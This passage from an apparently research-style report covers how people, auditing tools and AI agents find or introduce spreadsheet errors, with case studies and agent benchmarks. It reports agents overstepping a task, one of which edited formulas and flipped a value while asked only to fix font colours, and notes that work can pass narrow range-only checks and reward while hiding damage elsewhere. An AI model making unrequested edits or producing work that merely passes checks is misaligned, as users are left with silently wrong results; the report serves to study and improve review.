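|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic, or a number in place of a formula | 9 | 54% | 63% |
| Wrong cell | 7 | 39% | 68% |
| Wrong range | 7 | 47% | 71% |
| Wrong reference to another sheet | 3 | 19% | 28% |

One formula multiplied Englebert's pay rate by Daniels's hours. Only 14% of the students whose formulas used names corrected it, compared with 65% of the others, although the mistake was visible in the names. McKeever and colleagues suspect that students saw the expected name at the start of the formula and read no further. They couldn't confirm this because they recorded which cells the students selected but not what the students read.

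The two groups came from different courses, so this was not a randomised experiment, but they scored almost the same on the other kinds of error, which makes it less likely that one group was simply better. The students whose spreadsheet used names did 23 percentage points better on one error, a number in place of a formula, perhaps because a cell without names stood out.

### Kinds of error

Anderson gives the most detailed results on which errors people find. He also ran 11 auditing tools on the same spreadsheet. This table adds a last column to his results, showing whether a comparison would list the error, assuming that the old version didn't contain it.

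| Error | Found by people | Found by tools | Would a comparison list it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% | Only if an edit removed the variable |
| Incorrect range | 57% | 9% | Only if somebody changed the range |
| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% | 36% | Yes |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% | Yes |
| Mistyped data | 32% | 0% | Yes |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% | Yes, if it checks the type of value |

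A comparison would be most useful for the errors in the last two rows, which people seldom find by reading. It would take the reviewer straight to the cell, but they would still have to recognise the error. That is fairly easy when the list shows that a plus sign has replaced a multiplication sign. It is hard when somebody has mistyped a new month's sales figure, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Faulty logic in a new formula is even harder to recognise, because the reviewer has to know what the formula should calculate.

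A comparison won't list omissions like the West total or the unchanged Enron formula, and people may also be bad at noticing them. In experiments by Teo and Lee-Partridge, which Powell and colleagues summarise, students found mechanical errors (such as typing slips) most easily, then errors of logic, then omissions. They had much more trouble finding qualitative errors, like the 80 in F3, which don't make any number wrong yet.

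Anderson's participants, by contrast, found the omitted variable more often than any other error. Both results can be right, because it is easier to notice that a total skips a visible row than that a cost is missing from the workbook entirely. Detection rates for a whole category therefore depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

### Why people miss errors

The simplest explanation for missed errors is that people never look at the faulty cell. Bishop and McDaid tested this with a program inside the workbook that recorded which cells each participant selected and for how long. They counted a cell as inspected if the participant edited it or selected it for more than 0.3 seconds. Among the 44 participants with usable records, the share of cells inspected accounted statistically for 64% of the variation in errors corrected.

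Part of that relationship is automatic, since correcting an error requires editing the cell, which counts as inspecting it. More careful people may also visit more cells and recognise more errors. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, therefore ran an experiment that changed how many cells people visited. They randomly divided 16 software students into two groups of eight and gave one group a button that highlighted every cell the student hadn't yet inspected.

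| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Cells inspected | 64% | 90% |
| All errors corrected | 59% | 62% |
| Formula errors corrected | 63% | 63% |

The button sent people to many more cells but hardly improved their results, and the difference in errors corrected wasn't statistically significant. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result suggests that people often look at a wrong formula without seeing what is wrong.

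In the original experiment, one formula tested whether expenses exceeded 7,000, but the limit stated on the sheet was 70,000. Nearly all the professionals selected the cell twice, but 38% of them corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. The professionals who failed to correct it spent only slightly less time there than those who succeeded. Another formula took the wrong figure from a different sheet and wrongly multiplied it by four. Five of the 13 professionals corrected both errors. Six more saw that something was wrong but repaired the formula incorrectly, and four of them fixed the reference but left the multiplication.

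In the recordings, people also tended to check the first cell in a row or column of copied formulas and skip many of the rest, and students did this more than professionals. Someone reviewing edits to the budget this way might find North's sum in F2 correct and never select F3. A view of formula blocks would help prevent this.

Other explanations have less direct support. A wrong number may escape notice because it looks plausible, which would fit the IF formula above, but the recordings can't show what anybody thought of a number. Researchers could test this by planting the same faulty formula in two copies of a workbook, with inputs that make its result look normal in one and absurd in the other. Panko argues that people miss errors because they mostly rely on quick, automatic thinking, which gives them an answer without indicating how reliable it is. His explanation comes from general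 psychology, and the spreadsheet experiments don't measure this kind of thinking.

Panko found in 1999 that students were overconfident when they inspected a spreadsheet alone. People who believe they have found every error might plausibly stop looking too early, but measuring the students' confidence doesn't prove that it made them stop.

### People and auditing software

Auditing tools can appear better or worse than people at finding errors, depending on the errors. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a real company's spreadsheet and tested several tools on it. The best, SpACE and Spreadsheet Detective, scored 84% and 80%, and the worst, Excel Auditor with only its automatic features, scored 27%. Nixon both planted the errors and judged whether each tool had found them, which may have raised the scores. The 11 tools Anderson tested averaged 27%, ten percentage points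 below the people who inspected the same spreadsheet.

Aurigemma and Panko, who review both studies in their paper on human and software inspection, suspected that researchers tend to plant the kinds of errors that software can detect. They used spreadsheets that students had built from a written description of a company making slow cookers. Because the task had a known right answer, they could identify the students' own errors, of which there were 97 in 44 spreadsheets. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, without knowing whether it contained any errors. (The paper gives the number of inspectors as 44 in one place and 33 in another.)

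These inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. They found 69% of execution errors, where the builder had the right formula in mind but entered it incorrectly, and 48% of planning errors, where the idea was wrong. Planning errors made up 84% of the total. They are hard for software to detect because a formula based on a wrong idea can be consistent with its neighbours.

For the software test, five students ran Excel's error checking and Spreadsheet Professional on the same files. They already knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether the programs had usefully flagged them. They recorded five useful flags out of 970 opportunities (97 errors, each checked by five students with two programs), which the paper reports as 0.52%.

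That percentage exaggerates the gap. A program flags the same cells whoever runs it, so five students using it on the same error count as only one trial. If the five flags were for five different errors, the programs together found about 5% of the 97. This is still far below 56%, and the test favored the software in other ways. But the test covered only automatic flags, not the maps of copied formulas that had helped the Dartmouth auditors most.

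### Panko's objections to the research

In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko advises researchers to avoid seeded errors and use natural ones, which people made while building spreadsheets. Realistic seeding requires knowing which errors people make, how often they make them and how visible each one is. In the earlier paper, Panko and Aurigemma add that people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define. The experiments suggest that this matters more for software than for human readers, who found 56% of natural errors, close to the average of about 60% in Panko's nine experiments.

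Panko also wants at least 30 to 50 people in each group and random assignment of individuals, not whole classes. By this standard, Bishop and McDaid had too few professionals and far too few people testing the highlighting button, and the named-ranges study lacked random assignment. The 1996 experiment had only about 23 students per format, so its failure to find an effect of formulas is weaker evidence against such an effect than it may seem. Aurigemma and Panko acknowledge that their comparison wasn't a proper experiment, because different kinds of students did the two parts.

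Some of the other advice is about realism. Inspectors should get a thorough explanation of how the spreadsheet works before they start, and researchers should report the time spent and include people other than students. Panko also argues that researchers should test methods of finding errors rather than only measure how many errors people miss, and that a tool users like has little value if it doesn't reduce errors.

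### Marked cells and marked changes

In research on error finding, participants almost always review one finished workbook. Someone reviewing an edit also has the old version, and may have a display that marks the differences. None of the experiments above tests whether such a display helps people find errors. The six users who tried CompareXL rated its output, but their ratings don't measure how many errors they would have caught with it.

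The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a tool that marks suspicious formulas. Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Spreadsheet Debugging*, used a project cost estimate from the Enron files with 50 formulas. It already contained one range error, and they added eight more faults. They set up the tool to highlight four of the nine faults and no correct cells. They recruited 59 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had no highlighting, one had highlighting, and one had highlighting with two explicit warnings that the tool could miss faults. The first warning appeared before the task and the second when a participant clicked to finish. Participants had no fixed time limit.

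| Group | People | Faults found, out of 9 | Correct cells reported as faulty | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 20 | 5.60 | 2.40 | 11.3 |
| Highlighting | 20 | 4.05 | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| Highlighting and warnings | 19 | 6.26 | 3.15 | 10.9 |

People with highlighting but no warnings found fewer faults than people with no tool. Almost all of them reported exactly the four highlighted cells and stopped. They were very confident that the tool had helped them locate every fault. The user manual stated that the tool might miss some, but this made little difference. In the third group, which received warnings, 57% went back to the spreadsheet after the final one.

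The warnings clearly counteracted the harm, but it's uncertain whether highlighting with warnings is better than no highlighting. The difference between those two groups was 0.66 faults, and with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one fault fewer to two more. The warned group also reported more correct cells as faulty. The researchers chose a situation where the tool missed more than half of the faults, so a more accurate tool might do better. They also didn't pay participants extra for finding more faults.

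Professional auditors may trust coloured cells in the same way. In *Auditing spreadsheets*, Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016) presented an auditing tool to eight auditors at a large Dutch firm. One said of its colours, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." Half of the auditors doubted the tool's risk ratings. The interviews collected opinions and did not measure detection rates.

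Marks on changed cells could have the same effect. In the West edit, a reviewer who checked only the marked cells would probably find the hard-coded 80 but miss the total. But a change mark means only that somebody edited the cell, so reviewers might be less likely to treat the unmarked cells as safe.

An experiment could test whether seeing the old version, or having the changes marked, helps reviewers find errors. Every participant would get the same edited workbook and the same description of the requested change. One group would see only the new version, another would also see the old one, and a third would see both with the changes marked. The researchers would need to plant some faults in edited cells and others in formulas that should have changed but didn't, and report the results for each kind separately. Otherwise, the results could hide that participants with marked changes found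 more faults in the marked cells but fewer in the rest.

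## Reported cases of wrong formulas and ranges

Reports of real cases show how a particular error got into a spreadsheet, how it affected the result, and how somebody eventually found it. They also show what happens when nobody catches a wrong formula and people act on its result, which experiments with planted errors can't show. Case reports can't show how often such errors occur, because an error becomes a public case only if somebody finds it, thinks it worth mentioning, and is willing or obliged to disclose it. Field audits are a much better guide to frequency.

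### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work rather like insurance against borrowers defaulting. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which mainly invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out. In January 2013 the bank released a report by its internal task force, as announced in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). Among many other failings, the task force found a wrong formula in a spreadsheet that calculated Value at Risk (VaR). *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, a Yale case study by Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), defines VaR as an estimate of the most an investment could lose over a fixed time, such as one day, at a given level of confidence, such as 95%.

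The model needed to know how much certain rates changed, in relative terms. The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110:

| | Calculation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | (110 − 100) ÷ 105 | 9.5% |
| In the spreadsheet | (110 − 100) ÷ 210 | 4.8% |

The formula divides by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is always twice the average, so the formula halves every change. The rates then seem half as volatile as they are, which makes the portfolio look safer. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's report concluded that the error lowered VaR.

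In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office exceeded its own VaR limit for four days in a row, and also exceeded the higher limit for the whole bank. On 30 January it switched to the new model, and its VaR appeared to halve immediately. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives first-quarter figures of $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one. Some of the drop may have come from intended changes rather than the error, because the bank had replaced the whole method. It also isn't clear that the wrong formula affected every position.

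It is misleading to attribute the whole $6 billion loss to this error, as lists of famous spreadsheet errors often do, because the traders chose the trades. Zeissler and colleagues report that the traders increased the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months, and that they and their managers disregarded several other risk measures. The head of the office stopped the trading on 23 March, after the portfolio breached a separate limit based on changes in credit prices. Losses kept growing until December, partly because other investors knew what the bank held and traded against it. JPMorgan Chase's own slides from that July, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), describe the office's judgement, execution and escalation as poor. A correct VaR might have led somebody to stop the traders in February, but people who were ignoring other warnings might have ignored that one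 too, so there is no sound way to estimate how much of the loss the error caused.

JPMorgan found the error only after it started using the model. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reports that the bank hadn't tested the model properly and that staff ran it by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another. By May the bank had gone back to the old model.

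### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth at different levels of public debt in 20 advanced economies. For 1946 to 2009, they reported average growth of 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the paper widely. The 2013 US budget plan by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan used it as its only evidence on the effects of high debt.

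Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, found that the formulas for this period averaged rows 30 to 44 of a sheet instead of rows 30 to 49, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The formulas for 1790 to 2009 also stopped five rows short. The budget's total, which leaves out West, has the same fault.

The effect on the −0.1% figure is easy to check because few countries ever had such high debt. These are the growth rates in the economists' spreadsheet.

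| Country | Average growth with debt above 90% | In the range? |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 2.9% | Yes |
| Ireland | 2.4% | Yes |
| Italy | 1.0% | Yes |
| Japan | 0.7% | Yes |
| New Zealand | −7.9% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 2.4% | Yes |
| United States | −2.0% | Yes |
| Belgium | 2.6% | No |

Growth averages −0.1% across the first seven countries and 0.3% across all eight. The other four missing countries do not affect this figure because Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in the period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had separately excluded the years when Australia and Canada did. *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff's 2013 correction, also gives 0.3%. With the range repaired, growth still drops from 2.5% to 0.3% as debt passes 90%, so the paper's most striking result would have remained.

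Herndon and colleagues, however, calculated that growth above 90% was really 2.2%. Most of the gap comes from two choices that the economists made deliberately. One was to exclude some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The other was to give each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. New Zealand's one remaining year, a very bad one, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19. Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with every combination of the range error and these two choices:

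| Applied to the full data | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.2% |
| Range error | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weights | 1.9% |
| Range error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Range error and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

The last step to −0.1% comes from a copying slip, which turned New Zealand's −7.6% into −7.9%. As with the sales and tax edits in the budget, the effects don't simply add up. Each of the three lowers the average by 0.3 points on its own, but together they lower it by 2.2. The range error lowers it by between 0.2 and 0.5 points, depending on which of the other two have already been applied. Its average effect over all possible orders is about 0.3 points, or a seventh of the total.

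World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) goes too far in attributing the −0.1% growth figure to a basic Excel error. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) concedes the error but correctly calls its effect minor. He also defends equal weighting as normal practice that stops one country's peculiarities from dominating the average, and points out that the paper's three other estimates of growth at high debt were all close to 2.2%. Herndon and colleagues object that the paper never justified its weighting. The excluded years mattered a good deal. When Reinhart and Rogoff restored the missing years for New Zealand, their average rose to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on the source of that country's data.

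Nobody found the range error for three years. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce the published averages. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their data online, but not the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. According to the World Economic Forum, Herndon's professor Robert Pollin at first assumed that the student had made a mistake, and took about a month to change his mind. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critique was online 11 days later.

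### A currency formula in British Columbia

In September 2026, officials in British Columbia, Canada, confirmed that they had overstated expected natural gas revenue by about $1.46 billion over five fiscal years. CTV News' *B.C. confirms $1.46B in gas revenue forecast errors* reports that the largest of several errors occurred when energy ministry staff wrongly applied a formula across a spreadsheet. The province bases its forecasts on private estimates of gas prices, some in US dollars and some in Canadian dollars. Staff mistook Canadian-dollar estimates for US-dollar ones and converted them again. At an exchange rate of 1.40, for example, an estimate of 2.00 Canadian dollars would become 2.80. Correcting this error lowered the forecast price for 2026–27 by 44 cents per gigajoule.

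The energy minister, Adrian Dix, called the error a "serious mistake" but said that it affected forecasts and not the money the province received, according to Owen in *B.C. government confirms errors worth $1.46B in gas revenue forecasts*. The government's figure averages $292 million a year, about 2% of the $13.3 billion deficit it forecast for 2026–27. Money.ca cites a higher independent estimate of $500 million a year. It also cites an anonymous source who said that a currency error couldn't be the cause because most of the price estimates were already in Canadian dollars. This objection is odd, because the mistake Dix described was converting figures that were already in Canadian dollars. Still, the cause is less certain than in the other two cases, where the wrong calculation is public.

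If staff filled the conversion down a whole column, a map of formula blocks would show no breaks, even though a correct sheet would have one wherever an estimate was already in Canadian dollars. A safer design would record each estimate's currency in a separate column and have the formula check that column before converting. Every row could then correctly contain the same formula, and a break would again be suspicious.

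### Whether a correct earlier version existed

Would comparing these spreadsheets with earlier versions have exposed the errors? Only if the earlier versions didn't already contain them.

JPMorgan could have compared its new model with an older one. Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle* reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, said the bank had used the older model for several years. The two models used different methods, so comparing them formula by formula would probably have produced a long list of differences, nearly all of them intended. Comparing their results on the same portfolio would have been more useful. It would have shown VaR falling by about half, and someone would then have had to ask whether the new method was supposed to lower it that much. Working through one change by hand, such as the rise from 100 to 110, would have shown whether the formula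 was right.

It isn't clear when the wrong formula entered the new model. Comparing drafts would have shown the mistake if an early draft divided by the average and a later one by the sum, but not if the modeller typed the sum the first time.

The same uncertainty applies to Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. There is no public evidence of an earlier version with the right range. The formulas may have stopped at row 44 from the beginning, so that every version had the same error. Or somebody may have added the last five countries later, as the agent added West. A comparison would then have listed five new rows but not the averages, because nobody had edited them.

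Checks that need only one version of the spreadsheet would have worked better. For instance, a reviewer who changed Belgium's growth figure would have seen that the average stayed the same. Checking just beyond the end of each range might also have worked, but less reliably. In the column for debt above 90%, only one of the five missing rows contained a figure, so a tool that checked only the next cell could easily have found it empty.

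After repairing the error, the economists published a workbook containing both the old summary and the corrected one, so readers could see what the repair changed. While preparing it, they checked every cell and found a few blank entries that could also cause errors in the formulas. These blanks changed some of the published figures by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

In British Columbia, whether a comparison would have revealed the error depends on the previous forecast. If that forecast had left the Canadian estimates unconverted, the comparison would have shown a conversion added to those rows. Their values would also all have risen by the same proportion, the exchange rate, which is a strong clue. If staff had been converting those estimates for years, the formulas would have matched and the comparison would have missed the error.

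Pasting mistakes are easier to catch by comparing versions, because the sheet usually exists in some form just before the paste. In 2003 the Canadian power company TransAlta lost $24 million when a cut-and-paste error led it to buy more US transmission hedging contracts than it intended, at higher prices. Few details are public, but comparing the sheet with a copy saved before the paste would have shown every cell that changed. Comparison can still miss an error when the earlier version is correct. One formula in Enron's July gas sheet still divided by 30, which had been correct for June, so a comparison of the two sheets would have shown no change in that formula.

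There appears to be no well-sourced public report from 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent's spreadsheet edit causing a consequential error. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, since Excel's agent became generally available only last winter and Reinhart and Rogoff's error took three years to surface. A reviewer can compare an agent's edits to an existing workbook with the original, provided that somebody kept a copy from before the request. If the agent built the model from scratch, there is no earlier version to compare it with, as was the case for whoever had to check JPMorgan's model.

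## Benchmarks of AI agents that edit spreadsheets

There are almost no public reports of harmful edits by AI agents, so the main evidence on how often they make mistakes comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. In a typical spreadsheet benchmark, each task has a written request, a starting workbook and a reference workbook containing the right answer. The agent edits the starting workbook, and a program compares some or all of the cells in the result with the reference, so the agent loses marks only for mistakes that this comparison can detect.

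### What SpreadsheetBench checks

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard public benchmark, with 912 questions collected from Excel forums and blogs. Annotators worked out each answer from the replies and added the range where the answer belongs to the request, such as D2:D6, or the sheet's full range if the request affected the whole sheet. For most tasks they also made two more copies of the workbook with different data, including awkward cases such as empty cells that should contain zeros. The model writes a program, and the benchmark runs it on all three files. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, the answer has to be right in all three.

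Running the agent's program on several files tests whether the program works on other data, but not whether the finished workbook still gives correct results when its data changes. For example, a program that adds up a column in Python and writes the sum into a cell as a number will pass, because the sum is right in each file. The user may have needed a formula there instead.

Shortcut, which makes a spreadsheet agent, worked with the original researchers to prepare *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 400 of these tasks. Over half of the 912 tasks needed clarification or changes before a program could mark them reliably, often because a request had more than one reasonable answer. Shortcut says the benchmark checks only whether cell values are correct.

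*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) uses larger business workbooks, with an average of 11.8 sheets and 593.5 cells to change. In 100 of its 321 tasks, the agent has to find and repair errors without being told where they are. The benchmark gives two scores for tasks that do not ask for charts. The modification score is the share of target cells (those that have to change) whose calculated values match the reference. The accuracy score is the share of tasks in which every cell matches, including those the agent should leave unchanged.

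That second score makes *SpreadsheetBench 2* much better at detecting damage outside the target cells. Its definition of a match leaves unclear whether a cell with the right number but no formula would count. The grading must sometimes check more than values, because one task asked only for font colour corrections, and an agent that skipped them scored zero.

### Marking the West edit

In the budget example, the agent added West, replaced South's formula in F3 with 80, and left West out of the total in F6. A correct reference workbook would have a formula in F3 and a total of 270. Whether the agent loses marks for each fault depends on what the program compares.

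| What the program compares | 80 in F3 | Total in F6 |
|---|---|---|
| Values in West's row | Missed | Missed |
| Values in the whole sheet | Missed | Caught |
| Values in the whole sheet, after running the agent's program on files with other figures | Caught if the program writes 80, missed if it adds up South's quarters and writes the sum | Caught |
| Values in the whole sheet, after changing South's first quarter in the finished workbook | Caught | Caught |
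| Formulas in the whole sheet | Caught | Caught |

The original SpreadsheetBench uses the third method for requests that affect a whole sheet. Neither it nor *SpreadsheetBench 2* uses the fourth method, the input test described earlier for comparing two versions. Comparing formulas can falsely flag equivalent ones, such as =F2+F3+F4+F5 for the total.

This edit would get a fairly high modification score. If the program compares cells by address, 14 cells differ between the original budget and the reference, mostly because rows have moved. The agent has all but the total and the after-tax figure right, so it scores 86% (12 of 14), although its accuracy on the task is zero. If the agent had also repaired the total, every number in the sheet would be correct, and a benchmark that compares only values would give it full marks even though the 80 was still in F3.

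### Damage outside the checked cells

A narrow check can miss much of the damage an agent causes. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested agents on records other than spreadsheets, such as change requests and incident notes. In one task, three models caused damage in 20 runs. In 18 of those runs, the agent left the status field alone but altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan. The test environment's check counted all 18 as successes. Comparing the whole set of records before and after each run revealed the damage.

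Sabouri and colleagues cite a more general figure, that up to 27% of agent failures involve hidden damage despite results that look correct. They credit it to *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a 2025 survey by Rahman and colleagues that is not specifically about spreadsheets. The figure may come from an earlier experiment, since surveys mostly collect other people's findings. It is unconfirmed which experiment that was, or whether any of the failures involved a spreadsheet.

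There is no good reason to use the figure as an error rate for spreadsheet agents. Even if it applied to spreadsheets, it would be a share of failures, not of all edits, and "up to" means it is the highest of several values. For an agent that fails one task in five, it would mean hidden damage in at most 5.4% of tasks.

### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved quickly on the original benchmark. In 2024, Ma and colleagues measured about 18% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and 20% for Copilot in Excel on a small sample. These are the highest scores reported for each benchmark in 2026:

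| Benchmark | Agent or model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, all 912 tasks | WPS AI | 73.46% | June |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | GPT for Excel, using Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.5% | Undated |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | WPS AI | 50.86% | September |
| Excel Modeling Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.67% | October |
| MBABench-2.0 | Best of 20 agents | 16% | October |

The first score, for an agent in the Chinese office suite WPS, comes from 新浪网's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单,首次超越人类专家水平* (2026). The article's headline is that AI has passed the level of human experts. The agent's score beat the 70.48% that Google had reported for Gemini in Sheets. The human level is the 71.33% that four Excel experts scored on 50 of the tasks in 2024, so a lead of two points doesn't mean much.

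GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* sorts its agent's 30 misses on the Verified set into 11 real errors and 19 defensible answers that didn't match the reference. The company is judging its own product, but its assessment fits what Shortcut found about ambiguous requests. Strict matching can therefore fail good work, which adds to the problem of bad work passing when only values are compared.

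The 50.86% on *SpreadsheetBench 2* comes from 张 (2026), in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*. The best result in the original paper was 34.89%, by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only 12% on the debugging tasks. Newer models may do much better. Several of them are within two points of each other at the top of Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests the building of financial models.

The score on *MBABench-2.0* is low partly because of a stricter standard, which also covers qualities such as how easily someone can modify or audit the spreadsheet. But the agents also got many numbers wrong, with accuracy below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

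Sabouri and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that spreadsheet agents succeed on 44–70% of real-world tasks. That range is out of date, and it doesn't match the 2024 SpreadsheetBench paper they cite for it, in which no AI system scored above 24%.

For a reviewer, the gap between the two scores in *SpreadsheetBench 2* is more useful than any ranking. On financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.69% of target cells right on average, but only 34% of its workbooks were entirely correct. At that average, a task with 1,000 target cells would have about 100 wrong, and the reviewer would have to find them in a mostly correct workbook.

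### Errors in formulas and ranges

The debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* contain ten types of seeded error. Here is the share of target cells that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected for six of those types.

| Seeded error | Target cells put right |
|---|---|
| Formula that shows an error such as #REF! | 18.4% |
| Average over the wrong range | 27.3% |
| Number typed into a formula | 39.5% |
| Value counted more than once | 40.3% |
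| Relative reference that should be absolute, or the reverse | 56.5% |
| Wrong plus or minus sign | 86.6% |

When the error was an average taken over the wrong range, as in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, none of the eight models got more than 37.7% of the cells right. One wrong formula can affect hundreds of downstream values, so the percentages don't measure how many separate errors the models repaired. They also cover only the repair of existing errors, so they don't measure how often agents introduce new ones.

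To classify the agents' own mistakes, the researchers read a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts and defined six causes. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, then sorted the failures by cause. The two most common causes were insufficient inspection, where the agent edits before it has looked at enough of the workbook, and wrong target selection, where it makes a suitable change in the wrong cells.

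In one case of wrong target selection, the agent had to calculate a debt-to-equity ratio for Procter & Gamble. It copied the numerator of a neighbouring formula, which included short-term debt, and wrote =(F95+F90)/F103 instead of =F90/F103. One result was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. If the agent filled the same formula across the row, the formulas would be consistent, so a check for breaks in the pattern would not detect the error.

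The agent did much worse on a banking model. It wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding, without checking how the workbook was laid out, and got only 3 of 73 target cells right. It also filled cells that had to be empty for other formulas to work, and one formula that had worked before now showed #VALUE!.

The task most similar to the 80 in F3 is the one about font colours. The agent was asked to fix only the colours in a 13-sheet model, but it also began correcting formulas and changed one value from -0.3 to 0.3. The researchers classified this as misunderstanding the task because none of their six causes is specifically for unrequested edits.

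In *MBABench*, expert inspection found that Excel agents and ChatGPT Pro tended to hard-code values instead of entering the formulas behind them. *MBABench-2.0* also reports formulas nested too deeply to audit easily and timelines that work only for a fixed number of periods. However, it traces most of the wrong numbers to misread instructions or poor professional judgement rather than faulty formulas. For example, one agent had to pay staff every two weeks and gave them a full month's salary each time.

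None of these classifications shows how often an agent leaves a range too short. *SpreadsheetBench 2* assigns each failed task one main cause, so a short range could be counted as insufficient inspection, along with many other mistakes.

### Agents that inspect, edit and re-read

Both common causes of failure suggest that agents should look at more of the workbook before and after an edit. *Spreadsheet-RL*, from May 2026, trains a small open model to do this in a real copy of Excel. The model has separate tools for finding headings, reading ranges, filling in formulas, and recalculating the workbook and reading the results. It can read up to 20 things at once but must make edits one at a time. Its instructions are to inspect the relevant ranges, plan the smallest edit that will work, make it, check the values and formulas, and fix any problems.

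In training, the model attempts each task several times. After each attempt, Excel recalculates the workbook and a program compares it with the reference. An attempt earns a reward only if all the cells in the specified ranges match, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model's score rose from 12.0% to 23.4% on SpreadsheetBench, and from 8.4% to 17.2% on a new set of tasks from areas such as finance and supply chains. Both the training and the better tools and instructions contributed to the gain.

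The scores are low because the model is small, but the reward has a weakness that would affect a model of any size. The reward is based only on the specified ranges, so an agent that overwrote F3 while adding West's row could still earn the full reward if the ranges covered only that row.

*DUET*, from October 2026, improves the model's instructions without changing the model. It uses one agent to solve tasks, another to grade the solutions, and a third to revise the instructions of the other two in turn. With Claude Opus 4.8, this raised accuracy from 72.6% to 84.7% on test tasks from the Verified set. Two other methods that kept the grader fixed reached 81.6% and 82.8%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on improving the grader.

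An agent's checks catch some errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran into an error during a financial modelling task, such as a program crash, it fixed at least one error in 50% of cases and still got the whole workbook right in 45%. These errors are easy to recognise because the computer reports them.

An agent that misreads a request will not catch the mistake by checking its own work, because it compares the workbook with what it thinks the user wants. If it takes "add West" to mean adding a row, it will re-read the row, find four tens and a sum of 40, and conclude that the edit is correct. The agent that paid a full month's salary every two weeks could have checked each payment against the monthly salary and found a match. A reviewer can compare the workbook with what the user actually wants, such as a total that covers every region.

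*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that an agent's own tests only weakly predicted whether its code would pass hidden tests. Among comparable attempts, code that passed the agent's own final test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for code that failed it. Agents might do better or worse with spreadsheets, where they can at least recalculate and read the results.

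A second agent could help, since it might read the request differently, but *DUET*'s grader shows that a second agent isn't yet a dependable substitute for a reviewer. The researchers gave the grader pairs of finished workbooks, one right and one wrong, and it scored each workbook separately. Counting ties as half, it scored the right one higher in 71.9% of pairs before its instructions were improved and 72.8% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that the pairs may have been too easy to reveal better judgement, but the grader still missed more than a quarter of the available points.

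## What current comparison and AI tools display

A second agent can't yet replace a human reviewer, so review still depends heavily on what spreadsheet software shows the person checking an edit. Software companies describe this in help pages and product announcements, which are good evidence that a feature exists but not that its users notice errors. For example, the highlighting that Mukhtar and colleagues tested worked as intended, but without warnings it made people find fewer faults.

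### Spreadsheet Compare

Microsoft Spreadsheet Compare is a Windows program that comes only with enterprise editions of Office. It shows two files side by side, lists their differences underneath, and colours each difference by type. According to Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, green marks a change to an entered value and blue-green a change to a calculated value. Bright Hub's *What You Can Do with Excel Spreadsheet Compare* adds that purple marks a change to a formula.

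Microsoft's example is a workbook of quarterly figures with a year-to-date column. The old version has preliminary fourth-quarter figures, and the new version has the final ones.

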